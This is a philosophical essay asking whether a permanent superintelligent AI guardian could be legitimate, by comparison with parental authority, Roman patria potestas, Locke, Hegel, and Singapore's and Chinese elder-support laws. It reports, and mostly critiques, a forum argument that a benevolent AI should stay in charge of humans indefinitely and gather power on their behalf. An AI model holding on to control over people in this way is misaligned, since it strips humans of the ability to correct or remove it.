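# Generational Succession and Role Reversal: What a Superintelligent Guardian Would Lack

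## The argument from succession

Almost everyone accepts that parents may hold power over their children. Parents decide where a child lives and what the child eats, and they can use some force to keep the child out of the road. This power is temporary. Children grow up, and they often look after their parents in old age. Generational succession is this passing of authority from an older generation to a younger one as the older one ages and dies.

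Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the family as a model for how a machine far more able than people might look after them. The model is incomplete because a machine need not age or die, and the people in its care might never take its place. How much this matters depends on how far a parent's right to rule rests on that rule being temporary, and on whether something else could help justify the rule of a guardian that stays in power.

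A guardian holds power over another person, called a ward, for the ward's own good. A superintelligent guardian is an AI far more capable than any human that holds lasting power over people and uses it for their good. Nobody has built one. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) describes AI systems that could run hundreds of times faster than people, work with enormous amounts of information at once, and combine into groups larger and more effective than any collection of humans. Legitimacy is the moral right to hold power over someone, which is different from using that power well.

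### The child in the sand pit

On 14 January 2021 Alex Flint, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right goals or values), posted on the forum LessWrong about Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel, a philosopher, had asked which values it would be right to put into an AI, leaving aside the engineering question of how to put them there. He distinguished six things an AI might follow, including a person's literal instructions, that person's interests, and what morality requires. Flint noticed an assumption common to all six, that people will hand control over events to the AI, at least while it carries out the task. He called this the "Agency Hand-off Paradigm" and wanted proposals that did without it.

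Flint described a child in a sand pit. The parent has built the pit and will take away a shard of glass, but has no plan for where the sand should go and does not want to extract one from the child. Later the child learns to handle sharp things, and eventually the parent fades out of the child's life. Over the long run, control passes from the parent to the child. Flint asked whether people could build AI with that property.

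A commenter using the name jbash thought the comparison failed. The prediction that a child will grow up rests on a great deal of experience and a good model of development. Any particular child will probably overtake any particular adult in time, because the adult will be "first to age to the point of real impairment". Nothing comparable supports the hope that adult humans will become much better at running things. jbash remarked that people have urged one another to get wiser for as long as written records exist, with little result. An AI that had power over humans and wanted to do right by them would therefore have to stay in charge. It would expect to produce better outcomes than any human institution, including more freedom for each individual, and it would probably be correct. It might back off from a human who had modified themselves into its equal, though jbash doubted that the result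 would still be human.

Flint agreed in his reply that humanity already has more power than its wisdom warrants. He defined growing up as ceasing to want to destroy the world or make life miserable for one's peers. He thought very few living people had done this, and he did not count himself among them, but he had met some who seemed to have moved in that direction and believed more could. He wanted an AI that gives people a safe place to grow up and then fades away as they become fit to run the world, however long that takes. If that proves impossible, he said, "the AI should never fade away". Another participant suggested letting the people in the safe place decide whether the AI should fade away, since they would be wiser by then if the plan was working at all.

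jbash notes that in a family the child gets more able and the adult gets less able, until at some point the child overtakes the adult. Flint's answer covers only the child's growth. His AI does not weaken, and it leaves because it has concluded that it should.

### The argument in premises

The disagreement can be put as a short argument:

1. Parental power over children is legitimate partly because it passes on.
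2. The power of a superintelligent guardian would not pass on.
3. So the power of a superintelligent guardian would lack part of what makes parental power legitimate.

The conclusion is modest. It would show that such a guardian has no right to rule only if nothing else could make up for the missing part, and a departure date fixed in advance or a right of the wards to dismiss the guardian might do so. The argument mainly affects those who defend an AI guardian by comparing it to parents, because parents' authority has support that the guardian's might lack.

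Parental power may owe none of its legitimacy to the fact that it eventually passes to the children. A girl with an illness that will kill her at eight will never run her own life, look after her parents or have children, yet nobody thinks her parents have less right than other parents to make decisions for her. This suggests that the right comes from need. Small children cannot manage for themselves, so someone has to manage for them, and in most families the power passes to the children because that need ends. If so, succession is a by-product, and a guardian whose wards always needed it would do no wrong by keeping its power forever. jbash reaches a similar conclusion.

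The example refutes the strong claim that power which never passes on is never legitimate. It counts less against the argument's weaker claim. If a cure turned up, the girl's parents would begin to lose their power over her, and they would have no right to ensure that she stayed a ward however well she became. So perhaps parental power can be legitimate without passing on, as long as it would pass on if the ward became able. An AI guardian could meet that condition in principle, and Flint's is designed to.

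Need is also harder to establish in the AI case. Small children have no prior independence to lose when their parents take charge, but most of the adults an AI would care for already run their own lives more or less competently. That an AI could run their lives better does not show that they cannot do so themselves. For example, a man does not need a guardian just because his accountant would do his accounts better.

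Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose work Flint had discussed in the post, also argued in the thread against the claim that an AI guardian's power would not pass on. He agreed that people should use AI to gain time to grow up before they make the big decisions, but he thought the sand pit left out the rest of the world. While the child plays, others are building factories and armies and seizing resources, and the child will inherit nothing unless the parent fights for it. He thought the AI therefore has to gather power on behalf of humans and later hand it over. He expected this to be not much harder than gathering power for itself, which would reduce the whole problem to making a competent parent that is motivated to help the child.

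That may be right as engineering, but it changes what the transfer depends on. When a human parent dies, the house goes to someone regardless of how the parent felt about it at the end. In Christiano's version, humanity inherits only if the guardian still wants to hand over power, and by then nobody else may be strong enough to insist. He also raised the question of who would inherit. Humanity cannot receive the power collectively, so it would go to particular people and institutions. If they were the wrong ones, most people would have exchanged one guardian for another.

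### What "passing on" can mean

"Passing on" can refer to at least five different events in a family's life. An ageless guardian lacks some of them by its nature, and lacks others only if humans never catch up with it.

| Event | What it does to authority | Under an ageless guardian |
|---|---|---|
| The child matures | End by maturity: authority ends because the ward has become able to run their own life | Missing only if humans never catch up |
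| The parent declines | The holder loses strength and judgement, and with them the means to enforce anything | Missing by nature |
| The parent dies | End by death: authority ends because its holder has died, whatever the ward's abilities | Missing by nature |
| The child cares for the parent | Role reversal: the former ward becomes the carer of the former guardian | Missing by nature in the form that old age brings; otherwise possible only if humans overtake the guardian |
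| The child becomes a parent in turn | Taking turns: everyone who obeys at one stage of life can expect to rule at another | Missing only if humans never catch up |

The argument depends heavily on what catching up means. A daughter can open a bank account once she is good enough with money to manage it, and her mother's greater skill is then no reason to keep control. By that standard, humans would not have to match the systems that Aguirre describes, and jbash's point that the AI would always outperform them would be true but would not show that the AI should keep control. Flint's standard concerns what people want rather than how clever they are, and he estimates that most adults alive today would fail it.

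"Good enough to manage" is not a fixed mark either, because it depends on what there is to manage. A world full of superintelligent systems might be too dangerous or too confusing for an adult who copes perfectly well now. A guardian could make the surroundings easier to live in, and it would also have some control over whether its wards learn anything. A presidential column from the Association for Psychological Science describes the work of teachers and therapists as partly helping people form goals of their own, which involves a difficult balance between guidance and autonomy. It adds that the best students are the ones who challenge their mentors. A guardian that solved every problem before its wards met it would be kind in one sense, but it would also be a reason they never caught up, and it could then use their helplessness to justify staying.

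Unlike maturity, decline and death don't require anyone's decision, and the person in power cannot refuse them. AI systems also come to an end, since machines break and companies withdraw old models. But a system with copies in several places can survive the loss of any one machine, and switching off a guardian that holds real power takes someone with both the will and the means. Replacing one AI guardian with a newer one resembles a succession from the guardian's side, but the wards remain wards.

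Decline also matters because, unlike death, it brings the parent's ability down towards the child's while both are alive. The child is catching up with someone who is slowing, whereas humans under an AI guardian might have to catch up with something that was still improving.

An AI currently relies on people for electricity and hardware, but this differs from an aging parent's dependence on a child. The AI's dependence is there from the first day and would probably shrink as the system learned to maintain itself. A parent needs nothing from a baby but comes to need the child's help in old age, for example with the stairs.

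People would still take turns holding some power under an ageless guardian, because they would go on having children and would rule them at home, as their own parents had ruled them. But they could not expect ever to hold the guardian's position. A woman might have authority over her children at home and still be a ward everywhere else, under the same guardian that had charge of her grandparents, and her children would grow up to be in the same position. Whether this arrangement is fair depends on whether fairness requires a chance to hold some power or a chance to hold the power one has lived under.

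### Why good treatment does not settle it

Suppose a neighbour takes over a competent woman's savings without asking and doubles them. She is richer, but he had no right to do it. Parents, by contrast, often have the right to make decisions that others would make better. A father with dull ideas about education still gets to choose his child's school, within limits, and a better-informed stranger does not. Because someone can use power well without having a right to it, describing how well an AI guardian would treat people does not settle whether its power would be legitimate.

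Not everyone accepts that the distinction is fundamental. jbash's argument for keeping the AI in charge is roughly that the right to rule belongs to whoever would rule best. Forethought, a research organisation, has asked in a similar spirit whether the best future is one in which AIs make most of the high-stakes decisions instead of humans. Its essay addresses several worries, including power grabs and lock-in, where an arrangement becomes impossible to change. Lock-in is a worry even for someone who cares only about results. Children can start to undo their parents' mistakes once they grow up, but the mistakes of a guardian that stays in charge can continue indefinitely. Wards who are much less able than the guardian may also be unable to notice them.

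*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* makes a related argument about systems that do exactly what people intend. It claims that such systems would, by design, increasingly remove humans' power to control the world they live in. This is a strong claim about machines that do not yet exist, but it rests on a distinction that is hard to deny: good treatment can give people what they want without giving them a say in what happens.

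Gabriel's own test is closer to legitimacy than to good treatment. Because people disagree about what is valuable, he argues for principles that treat them fairly and command widespread support. A guardian that served everyone well by the standards of one contested philosophy would not pass. Even a guardian that began with nearly universal support would have trouble later, since people born two centuries into its rule would have had no part in giving that support. Parents do not get their children's agreement either. But unlike a permanent ward, a child who grows up can approve of the upbringing or reject it as a free adult, when the parents no longer have power over the answer.

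### Pulling the five apart

In an ordinary family all five events tend to happen together over a few decades, so ordinary families are poor evidence about which of them matters. John Locke and G. W. F. Hegel both tied the end of parental power to the child's coming of age, but a reader who agreed with them could have been thinking of families in which the parents also grew old and died. Institutions that kept one of these features and dropped another are better evidence. A Roman father, for instance, ordinarily kept legal power over a grown son until the father died, so reaching maturity did not free the son. If that power looks wrong even though it was sure to end, then an end by death is not a full substitute for an end by maturity.

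Such comparisons are rougher than an experiment. Rome differed from a modern household in many ways besides when sons became free, and people putting up with an institution does not show that it had a right to their obedience. But the comparisons can test a claim about one feature against a real case where people lived without it.

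## Roman fathers and modern parents

Roman fathers had a legal power over their children called *patria potestas* ("the father's power"). In theory, it was almost absolute and lasted until the father died, even if his children were already adults (Arjava 2012, *Paternal Power in Late Antiquity*). Gaius, a jurist of the second century AD, wrote in book 1 of his law textbook, the *Institutes*, that hardly any other people gave fathers so much power, though he had heard of something similar among the Galatians (translated in Poste 1904, *Gai Institutiones*).

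Modern parents, by contrast, normally lose their authority while they are still in good health.

### What the father's power covered

A Roman father legally owned everything his children had. Macmillan's *The Roman Family*, a textbook chapter, notes that this applied to sons and daughters of any age while he lived, although grown children managed their own money and belongings in practice. A forty-year-old merchant with a living father was legally trading with his father's money. From the time of Augustus, what a son earned as a soldier was an exception.

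Children under this power also needed their father's consent to marry. He could sell them through the same ceremony used to sell slaves, although by Gaius's day fathers did this almost only as a step towards setting a child free. If a court ordered a father to pay for his son's theft, he could still hand over the son instead. In principle, fathers also had the power of life and death over their children, though Macmillan says they rarely used it.

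The power extended to a son's children. A man of thirty-five with a living father usually had no legal power over his own children, because their grandfather had it. Women never held it, even over their own children.

Paternal power over a son came from his birth in a valid Roman marriage, or from adoption, and it belonged to the senior living man in the male line. The son's age made no difference because the power did not depend on his being unable to cope. A son under this power could hold public office, and in public business the jurists treated him like any head of a household. He could even become consul, one of the two chief magistrates, while his father still owned everything he had. If his father then decided to free him, the jurists held that the son himself could preside over the ceremony as magistrate.

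Roman guardianship, unlike paternal power, did depend on the child's need. A boy with no living father or grandfather got a guardian, who lost his authority when the boy reached puberty. Gaius said that natural reason required this kind of guardianship and believed that every state had it, whereas he presented paternal power as almost uniquely Roman. The jurists disagreed about how to tell when a boy had reached puberty. Gaius's school judged each boy by his physical development, while a rival school went by age alone and set the age at fourteen. After that, a curator managed the young man's property until he was fit to look after it himself.

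Guardians also faced checks that Gaius does not mention for fathers. Many had to give security before they started. A magistrate could remove a guardian he suspected of misconduct, and a ward who had reached puberty could sue his guardian over how his property had been managed. An orphan of fourteen could therefore own property and sue the person who had managed it, while a consul whose father was still alive might be able to do neither.

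### The father who lost his mind

A father who went mad kept his power. The jurist Ulpian, writing in the early third century, reasoned that paternal power was established by custom and ended only in recognised ways, which did not include insanity. The mad father went on acquiring whatever his son acquired. Even children conceived after the madness began came under his power at birth.

This caused practical trouble because a father who could not understand the question could not consent to his child's marriage. The jurists came to accept that a madman's daughter could marry without his consent, but they remained unsure about his son. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian let the son marry too, while leaving the father's power in place.

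Under Ulpian's rule, neither the son's growing competence nor the father's decline changed who was legally in charge. Of the five events set out earlier, only the father's death reliably did so.

### Leaving a living father

A father could release a child early through emancipation. The Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest law code, provided that a father who sold his son three times lost his power over him, and lawyers used this rule to let fathers release their sons. The father sold the son to a friend in front of five witnesses and a man holding a pair of bronze scales. The friend freed the son, who fell back into his father's power. They did this a second time, and the third sale ended the father's power. Usually the friend then sold the son back so that the father could be the one to free him, which gave the father rights to inherit from the son. For a daughter or a grandchild, one sale was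 enough.

All of this depended on the father's willingness. Gaius says that a daughter could not compel her father to emancipate her, even if he had adopted her. He contrasts her with a wife under her husband's legal control, who could force him to release her by sending notice of divorce. An emperor could occasionally intervene, as Trajan did when he made a father emancipate a son he had mistreated, but an ordinary son could hardly count on that.

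Emancipation also had drawbacks. A freed son left his legal family as well as his father's power, so after his father's death he could not become his younger brother's guardian by right of kinship. A grandfather could also free his son but keep his young grandson in his power.

Gaius records a few other ways a father's power could end. A son who became the priest of Jupiter left his father's power, as did a daughter who became a Vestal Virgin. A father who lost his citizenship also lost his power over his children, because a foreigner could not hold such power over a Roman.

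### How many grown men it affected

Most of the men who escaped did so because their fathers died, and Roman fathers died early by modern standards. In *Simulation of Roman family and kinship*, a chapter of *Patriarchy, Property and Death in the Roman Family*, Saller (1994) used a computer simulation to estimate which relatives a Roman was likely to have at each age. The program simulated births, marriages and deaths in a model population month by month, at rates that varied with age.

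*Growing up fatherless in antiquity* (Scheidel, 2006) sets out the assumptions behind Saller's scenarios. In the "Ordinary" scenario, for the general population, women first marry at twenty on average and men at thirty, and female life expectancy at birth is 25 years. Two "Senatorial" scenarios, for the elite, lower the marriage ages to fifteen and twenty-five, and one of them raises life expectancy to 32.5. In these scenarios, 28 to 37 per cent of people had lost their father by the age of fifteen, and 49 to 61 per cent by twenty-five, the age at which Roman men became free of curators.

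A rough calculation extends this to other ages. *Estimated Life Expectancy in the Ancient World* adapts the historian Bruce Frier's life table for the Roman Empire, which gives the approximate chance of dying in each five-year stretch of life. A man of thirty-five has about a 12 per cent chance of dying before forty and, if he survives, about a 14 per cent chance of dying before forty-five. Multiplying his chances of surviving each stretch gives the chance that he will be alive when his child reaches a given age. The table below does this for fathers of three ages.

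| Age of child | Father 30 at the birth | Father 35 at the birth | Father 40 at the birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% alive | 76% alive | 71% alive |
| 20 | 56% | 50% | 42% |
| 30 | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| 40 | 13% | 7% | 3% |

These percentages can be checked against Saller's. For a father of thirty-five, the same method leaves 37 per cent of children fatherless at fifteen, the top of Saller's range for that age, and 63 per cent at twenty-five, slightly above his range. Frier's table assumes a lower life expectancy at birth, 21 years, so slightly higher figures are unsurprising. In a simulation Saller published in 1987, 19 per cent of men had a living father at thirty, but he replaced that simulation in his 1994 work.

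About a quarter of Roman men had a living father at thirty. Somewhat fewer were still under their father's legal power, because some fathers had emancipated their sons. Hardly any of the fatherless men would have had a living grandfather to hold that power instead, so roughly three-quarters of men at thirty were legally independent because the relatives who would have held power over them had died.

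Scheidel found that Saller's results hold up fairly well when the assumptions change. Saller used gravestones to infer that men married late, but gravestones mostly record people in towns, and men in the countryside may have married younger. Scheidel calculated that a child born to a man of thirty was only 10 per cent more likely to lose him within fifteen years than a child born to a man of twenty. Newer life tables have higher death rates for young and middle-aged adults, which would leave somewhat more children fatherless.

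If fathers do not die, every percentage in the table becomes 100. The share of men under power at thirty roughly quadruples, and at forty it rises from about one in fourteen to all except the few whose fathers chose to release them. The grandchildren rule makes this worse. If each man has two sons when he is thirty-five and nobody dies, the first father has 62 male descendants in the male line when the fifth generation is born. The oldest are 140, and without emancipation none of the 62 owns the house he lives in or has legal power over his own children.

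Saller argued that historians had exaggerated the harshness of Roman fathers, and that affection and duty ran in both directions between parents and children. Early death was part of his case, since many men lost their fathers before they could live as adults under their power. It is plausible that the Romans could put up with such a strong power only because fathers died. We cannot prove this from the numbers, because Roman sons also had spending money and a father might free his son from his power, and no Roman population with long-lived fathers exists for comparison.

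The same figures show that a father's death often came too early or too late, since its timing had nothing to do with whether his children were ready. About a third of Roman children lost their father before fifteen, when they still needed someone to look after them. Scheidel found that in most such cases no paternal uncle or grandfather was alive and able to take over as guardian. A quarter of men, on the other hand, were still waiting at thirty for their father's authority to end.

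A father's death did not always free his daughter, either, and might only give her a new guardian. When a Roman died leaving a son and a daughter, the son's guardianship ended at puberty but his sister's could continue for life. Gaius saw no good reason for this. Women of full age ran their own property, he wrote, and the usual claim that they were easily deceived was "rather specious than true". The guardian's approval was often a formality that a magistrate could force him to give. But fathers who had emancipated a daughter, and former masters of freed slaves, could usually refuse to approve a woman's will, and Gaius says plainly that this rule protected their own inheritance. A freeborn woman left guardianship by having three children.

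### Authority that ends while the parents live

In most countries today, parental authority ends on the child's eighteenth birthday. The birthday is a proxy for maturity, but it works as a fixed term because no one examines the child. A reckless eighteen-year-old becomes independent on the same terms as a careful one. Gaius's rivals also preferred to judge a boy's maturity by his age rather than by inspecting him.

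A woman who has a child at thirty and lives to eighty holds authority over that child for eighteen years and is then the parent of a free adult for thirty-two. Under the Roman rule, a man who had a son at thirty and lived to eighty would hold authority over him until the son was fifty.

John Locke gave the best-known defence of ending parental authority early, in chapter VI of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He was arguing against Robert Filmer, who had derived the power of kings from the power of fathers, so that subjects were like children who never outgrew their king's authority. Locke replied that a father's power is itself temporary, because it comes from the duty to look after children who cannot yet reason well enough to direct themselves. He compared a child's subjection to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows and finally drop off.

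On Locke's account, a father's power comes more from caring for the child than from the blood tie, so a father who abandons his child loses it and a foster-father who raises the child gains it. The child becomes free, as the father did, once he has enough reason to know the law he lives under and keep within it. English law presumed this ability at twenty-one.

Locke held that children's duty to obey their parents ends with childhood, but their duty to honour them lasts as long as the parents live. By honour he meant respect, gratitude and support where parents need it, and how much children owe depends on how well their parents raised them. Honour gives parents no right to command. In Locke's example, a king owes his mother honour but is not under her authority.

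G. W. F. Hegel also distinguished two ways a family ends, in sections 177 and 178 of his *Philosophy of Right* (1821). It dissolves ethically when the children come of age, and naturally when the parents die. By "ethical" Hegel meant belonging to the shared life of institutions such as the family and the state, as opposed to biology. Children who come of age are recognized as legal persons, able to hold property and start families of their own. (Hegel expected sons to head these families and daughters to marry into them.) The family they came from then recedes into the background. When the parents die, and especially the father, someone inherits the family's property.

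Hegel discussed the triple sale and complained that a Roman son never legally came of age. In his terms, Rome had let the natural ending take the place of the ethical one. A son became a person with property because his father died, and the law gave no weight to his upbringing, which Hegel thought should aim at independence.

### A parent who does not age

Suppose a woman stops ageing at forty. Illness cannot kill her, and her mind stays sharp. She has a son, and on his eighteenth birthday she gives up all authority over him. He goes to work, marries and eventually looks much older than she does. At eighty he asks her for advice about his knees and decides not to follow it.

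On Locke's view, this family lacks nothing as far as authority goes. The mother's power rested on her son's need for care and ended when that need did, and staying alive gives her no claim to regain it. He still owes her honour, although the part of that duty that involves supporting a frail parent hardly applies. Hegel would agree about the son's status, because he is an adult and a person in law whether or not his mother ever dies. If they are right, the premise that parental power is legitimate partly because it passes on needs narrowing. Parental power must end when the child matures, but its legitimacy doesn't depend on the parent's death.

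The family has still lost something, because Hegel's natural ending never comes and no one inherits. The ageless mother keeps the house and the savings, and if she is careful she grows richer every decade. Locke wrote that a father can leave his estate to whichever child pleases him, and that the hope of getting it keeps grown children obedient long after they owe any obedience. A mother who never leaves her estate to anyone could still lend from it, and a son who cannot afford a home without her may feel pressure to obey her even though he is legally free.

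Locke also described how habit can preserve authority after its justification has ended. He supposed that in the earliest societies, grown children kept letting their father settle disputes because they trusted him and were used to it, and that fathers became kings this way without anyone quite deciding they should. He noted that this was more likely if the father lived long. Locke thought such a king ruled by the tacit consent of adults, which made his power different in kind from a father's power over a child. But if the same capable mother led a family for three hundred years, it would be hard to tell which of her descendants had consented and which had never known anything else.

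A mother might refuse to let go of her grown son. When he is thirty, she might still read his letters and take his wages, sincerely believing that she manages them better. In a modern country he can move out, and if she tries to stop him, the police and the courts will take his side, so he does not need her to die to be free of her. Without the courts, he would be in the position of a Roman son whose father would not emancipate him, except that the Roman could expect to outlive his father.

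The case for regarding death as a safeguard is that it limits how long a rare failure can last. Suppose that one parent in a hundred refuses to release a grown child, and nobody can make them. If those parents die forty years later, the loss averages about five months per child, and a society can absorb that, although all of it falls on one child in a hundred. If the parents never die, those children are never released, and under the Roman rule neither are their descendants in the male line.

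A Lockean can reply that this shows only that the father's death limits the damage. A man whose father wrongly controls him until he is fifty has still lost thirty years, and the father had no right to any of them just because he would eventually die. This seems right, and the Roman case supports it, since a man who was fit to be consul was not protected from anything by being unable to own a house.

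The answer does not make the safeguard unnecessary, because Locke himself thought that legitimacy required some protection against the person in power. In the next chapter of the *Second Treatise*, he argued that an absolute monarch's subjects are in an unacceptable position partly because they have no independent judge to appeal to when he wrongs them. By that reasoning, a parent's authority over a child is acceptable when someone else can make sure it ends on time. The claim that nothing is lost if authority ends on time is true of the ageless mother who lives under a court, but it is much less reassuring if no court could overrule her, even if she fully intends to keep her word.

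### The ward who never catches up

The son in these examples becomes roughly as capable as his mother. A superintelligent guardian's wards might never come close to matching its abilities, and the two views treat them differently.

Locke's test is whether the child is capable enough to manage his own life, however much more capable the parent is. A brilliant lawyer's dull son becomes free at twenty-one if he can understand the ordinary rules he has to live by, and he stays free even when he makes decisions that would appal his father. jbash's argument for keeping the AI in charge relies on how much more capable the AI is than humans, a standard Locke rejected for fathers.

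Locke did accept permanent authority over people who never reach that lower bar. Someone whose mental incapacity prevents them from ever understanding the law stays under the care of others for as long as the incapacity lasts. On his view, an ageless guardian could rightly hold power over such a person for the person's whole life. The danger is in deciding who falls below the bar. Locke left that decision to the law of the land, which set an age at which people were presumed to have reached the bar. A guardian that decides for itself, by comparing its wards with itself, will find them all unready.

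In Hegel's account, coming of age depends partly on recognition by others. A person whom the law recognizes as owning property and founding a household has come of age, even if a far more intelligent being exists. The account also implies that a guardian whose wards never become independent has failed, because the purpose of an upbringing is to lead to independence.

If the safeguard is the guardian's death, even a ward who falls short of the guardian's standard will go free when the guardian dies. This is most useful to capable wards whom the guardian has misjudged or never meant to release. It does little for a ward who cannot cope alone and needs another guardian the next day, as fatherless Roman children did.

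With an ageless guardian that promise is empty, so anyone who was counting on it needs something else that ends the authority without the guardian's agreement. For modern children, parental authority ends at a set age, even if the parents are still alive, but this works because the courts that enforce it are stronger than parents.

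## Children who come to care for their parents

The ageless mother would never need her son to help her up the stairs. Most parents who live long enough do need such help, and it often comes from the child they once looked after. This role reversal may be just a normal result of raising a child well, but it might also help to justify the parents' earlier authority. It could repay the parents, put them and their child on a more equal footing over time, and give parents who expect to need their children a reason to treat them decently.

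Families mostly arrange this care among themselves. Singapore and China have made it a legal duty, so their laws have to specify what the child must provide and what happens if the child refuses.

### Reverence as well as support

Much of the moral background in both countries is Confucian. In the *Analects*, a collection of sayings that Confucius's followers compiled after his death, the disciple Ziyou asks about filial piety, the virtue of a good son or daughter. Confucius answers that people now take it to mean feeding their parents, but they feed their dogs and horses too, and without reverence there is no difference (book 2). He tells another disciple that the hard part is the expression on one's face, and that it is not enough for young people to do the heavy work and serve their elders first at meals.

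Reverence includes much deference. A son who thinks his parents are wrong may gently tell them so, but if they ignore him, he should stay respectful and keep working for them without complaint (book 4). Confucius also praises a son who keeps to his father's ways for three years after the father dies (book 1). The child takes over the work of care but not the right to give orders. The father's wishes keep some force even after his death, when a Roman son would have been free.

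In book 17 of the *Analects*, the disciple Zai Wo complains that three years of mourning for a parent is too long and that one would be enough. Confucius remarks that a child spends its first three years in its parents' arms. Although the numbers match, his remark makes more sense as an argument from gratitude than as a call for repayment, because the parents are dead and get nothing back.

### Singapore's law on payment

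According to the National Library Board's *Maintenance of Parents Act*, 50 members of Singapore's parliament voted for the bill at its second reading in July 1994, and 13 voted against it or abstained. Supporters accepted that few children abandoned their parents, but they wanted a safeguard as the population aged. Parliament passed an amended version in November 1995, after a select committee recommended a special tribunal to run the scheme.

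The current text of Singapore's *Maintenance of Parents Act 1995* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1995) allows residents aged sixty or over who cannot afford basic needs such as food, shelter and medical care to ask a tribunal to order one or more of their children to pay them an allowance or a lump sum. The children must be twenty-one or over, and may be adopted children or stepchildren. The tribunal must find the order just and equitable, and the child must be able to pay after supporting their own spouse and children. The tribunal also considers how the parent spent their savings.

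Parents must first take a new claim to a government Commissioner, who can refer the family to conciliation. The Tribunal may dismiss a claim or reduce the payment if the child proves that the parent abandoned, abused or neglected them. If the Tribunal makes an order and the child doesn't pay, the Family Court can enforce it in the same way as maintenance for a wife or child.

Few parents use the Act. The Ministry of Social and Family Development's *Data On The Number Of Cases Lodged With The Commissioner* records 317 cases between January 2019 and September 2021. Of these, 289 ended at the Commissioner's office and 28 went on to the Tribunal. Slightly over 100 parents sought an order in 2022, according to *Speech by Mr Eric Chua, Senior Parliamentary Secretary*. *For family and fairness*, an article in the ruling party's magazine, Petir, reports that applications fell from 110 in 2011 to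 29 in 2021. That must be a narrower count, because the ministry recorded 76 cases in the first nine months of 2021.

The low numbers do not prove that nearly all parents get the support they need. *Public Consultation on the Amendments to the Maintenance of Parents Act*, from the government's public feedback unit, REACH, describes a destitute father in a welfare home. One of his sons, a manager with rental income, refused to support him. The father would not file a claim because he feared damaging his relationship with this son and losing the chance to see his other children.

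A workgroup that drew up amendments to the Act first planned to let the Commissioner claim on behalf of such parents without their consent. But a third of the more than 1,000 survey respondents thought the parent's wishes should count, and focus groups worried that the parent would be distressed. The workgroup settled for a power to find the children and require them to attend conciliation.

### China's law on visits

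China's legislature revised its 1996 law on the rights of the elderly in December 2012, and the revision took effect the following July. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Protection* (2018) requires children to support parents aged sixty or over financially, look after them in daily life and, in the English translation, "spiritually comfort them". The children's spouses must help.

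Family members who live apart from an elderly relative should visit or send greetings often, according to the clause that drew the most attention in *中华人民共和国老年人权益保障法* (full Chinese text in FAOLEX, a United Nations database). Employers must respect the children's right to take leave for these visits. Children must also maintain their parents' house and farm their parents' land, or find someone who will, and the parents keep the proceeds.

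A parent whose children refuse support can go to mediation or straight to court. Village or neighbourhood bodies and the child's employer should also press the child to comply, and serious cases can lead to police penalties or prosecution. The visit clause is vaguer, with no set number of visits and no punishment of its own, and China Daily (2013) reported that many people doubted anyone could enforce it. According to China Digital Times, the law professor Xiao Jinming, one of the drafters, said the main aim was to stress that elderly people have a right to ask for emotional support. Even so, in the first ruling after the change, a court in Wuxi ordered a couple to visit the woman's mother or risk fines and even detention.

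Other courts have set the number of visits themselves. In a model case published by the Supreme People's Court (2021), a sick widower named Chen lived with his youngest daughter and wanted to see more of the other two. The court ordered the two older daughters to visit him at least once a month and contribute to his living costs, and all three to share his medical bills. He had also asked that the three take turns looking after him when he was ill, but the published order does not include this. A court in Jiangxi likewise backed a mother who wanted monthly visits (China Daily, *Court orders children to visit elderly mother*).

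In its comments on Chen's case, the Supreme People's Court admitted that visits are much harder to enforce than payments, and that children who come willingly do far more good. Huanqiu's *“常回家看看”入法已近十年实施情况如何* (2021) reports on the press conference where the court released the cases. An official there said that forcing people to visit had poor social results and that judges had relied more on mediation and counselling since 2016. The official added that disputes over emotional support had increased, but gave no national figure.

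### Care without command

Neither law gives the child authority over the parent. Chinese children who support a parent may not interfere with that parent's property or decision to divorce or remarry. In Singapore, a daughter who pays her father's rent gets no say in how he lives. Since July 2024 the Tribunal has been able to make payments depend on the parent following directions, which the Tribunal gives rather than the child. Chua gives the example of counselling for gambling addiction.

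Someone else may have to make decisions for a parent who loses mental capacity, and that person need not be one of the parent's children. Under Chinese law, elderly people who are still competent can agree in advance on a guardian, who may be a relative, a friend or an organisation.

In an ordinary role reversal, the child takes over the work and burdens of care. A woman who cooks for her mother every day does not gain the authority her mother once had over her, and she would be overstepping if she tried to set her mother a bedtime. Any argument that role reversal makes parental authority fair therefore has to rely on the care itself, because the child does not get a turn at ruling the parent.

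### What grown children owe

Philosophers disagree about why children should look after their parents, and their answers affect whether this later care helps to justify the parents' earlier authority.

According to the debt theory, children owe their parents something in return for the money, sleep and years their parents gave up to raise them. But small children never agreed to borrow anything, and a sickly child who cost twice as much to raise does not seem to owe twice as much. A debtor can also repay a creditor and then end contact, whereas a son who has spent as much on his parents as they spent on him cannot reasonably stop phoning them.

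Even if children owe their parents a debt, repaying it does little to justify the parents' earlier power over them. A daughter who dies at twenty has repaid nothing, and nobody concludes that her parents had no right to send her to school. Also, if being under someone's authority calls for compensation, the child should receive it, but on this theory the child who obeyed her parents must also compensate them.

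The gratitude theory holds that grown children should respond out of love to what their parents did for them, without trying to match the money and effort it took. Locke held a version of this, since he thought the honour due to parents depends on how well they raised the child. Singapore's defence for abused children fits the theory fairly well, but China's law fits it badly, because children there may not refuse support by giving up their inheritance or "for other reasons", with no exception for parents who mistreated them. Popular opinion in Singapore may be closer to the Chinese rule than to Singapore's own. Chua cites a 2019 survey in which 96 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 agreed that they had a duty to care for their parents regardless of the parents' qualities and faults. Agreeing with this in a survey is easier, though, than paying an abusive father every month.

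Children's gratitude may be evidence that their parents used their power well, but it can't have given the parents the right to that power, because it comes only after they have used it. It is also imperfect evidence, since a boy whose father taught him never to question his elders may be grateful for an upbringing that harmed him.

Jane English rejected the language of debt in *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (1979). If you ask a neighbour to take in your mail, you owe her a similar favour. But children do not ask for their parents' sacrifices, and English thought these tend to produce friendship instead of debts. Friends help each other according to need and ability, regardless of who has done more, and their duties last only as long as the friendship does. A critic can reply that friends may drift apart without doing anything wrong, but a man who drifts away from his ailing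 mother seems to have failed her.

If English is right, a fifty-year-old daughter's care for her mother depends on how the two get on now, so it cannot explain why her mother had authority over her when she was five. Her care may even depend on that authority having ended, because it is hard to be friends with someone who can still take your wages.

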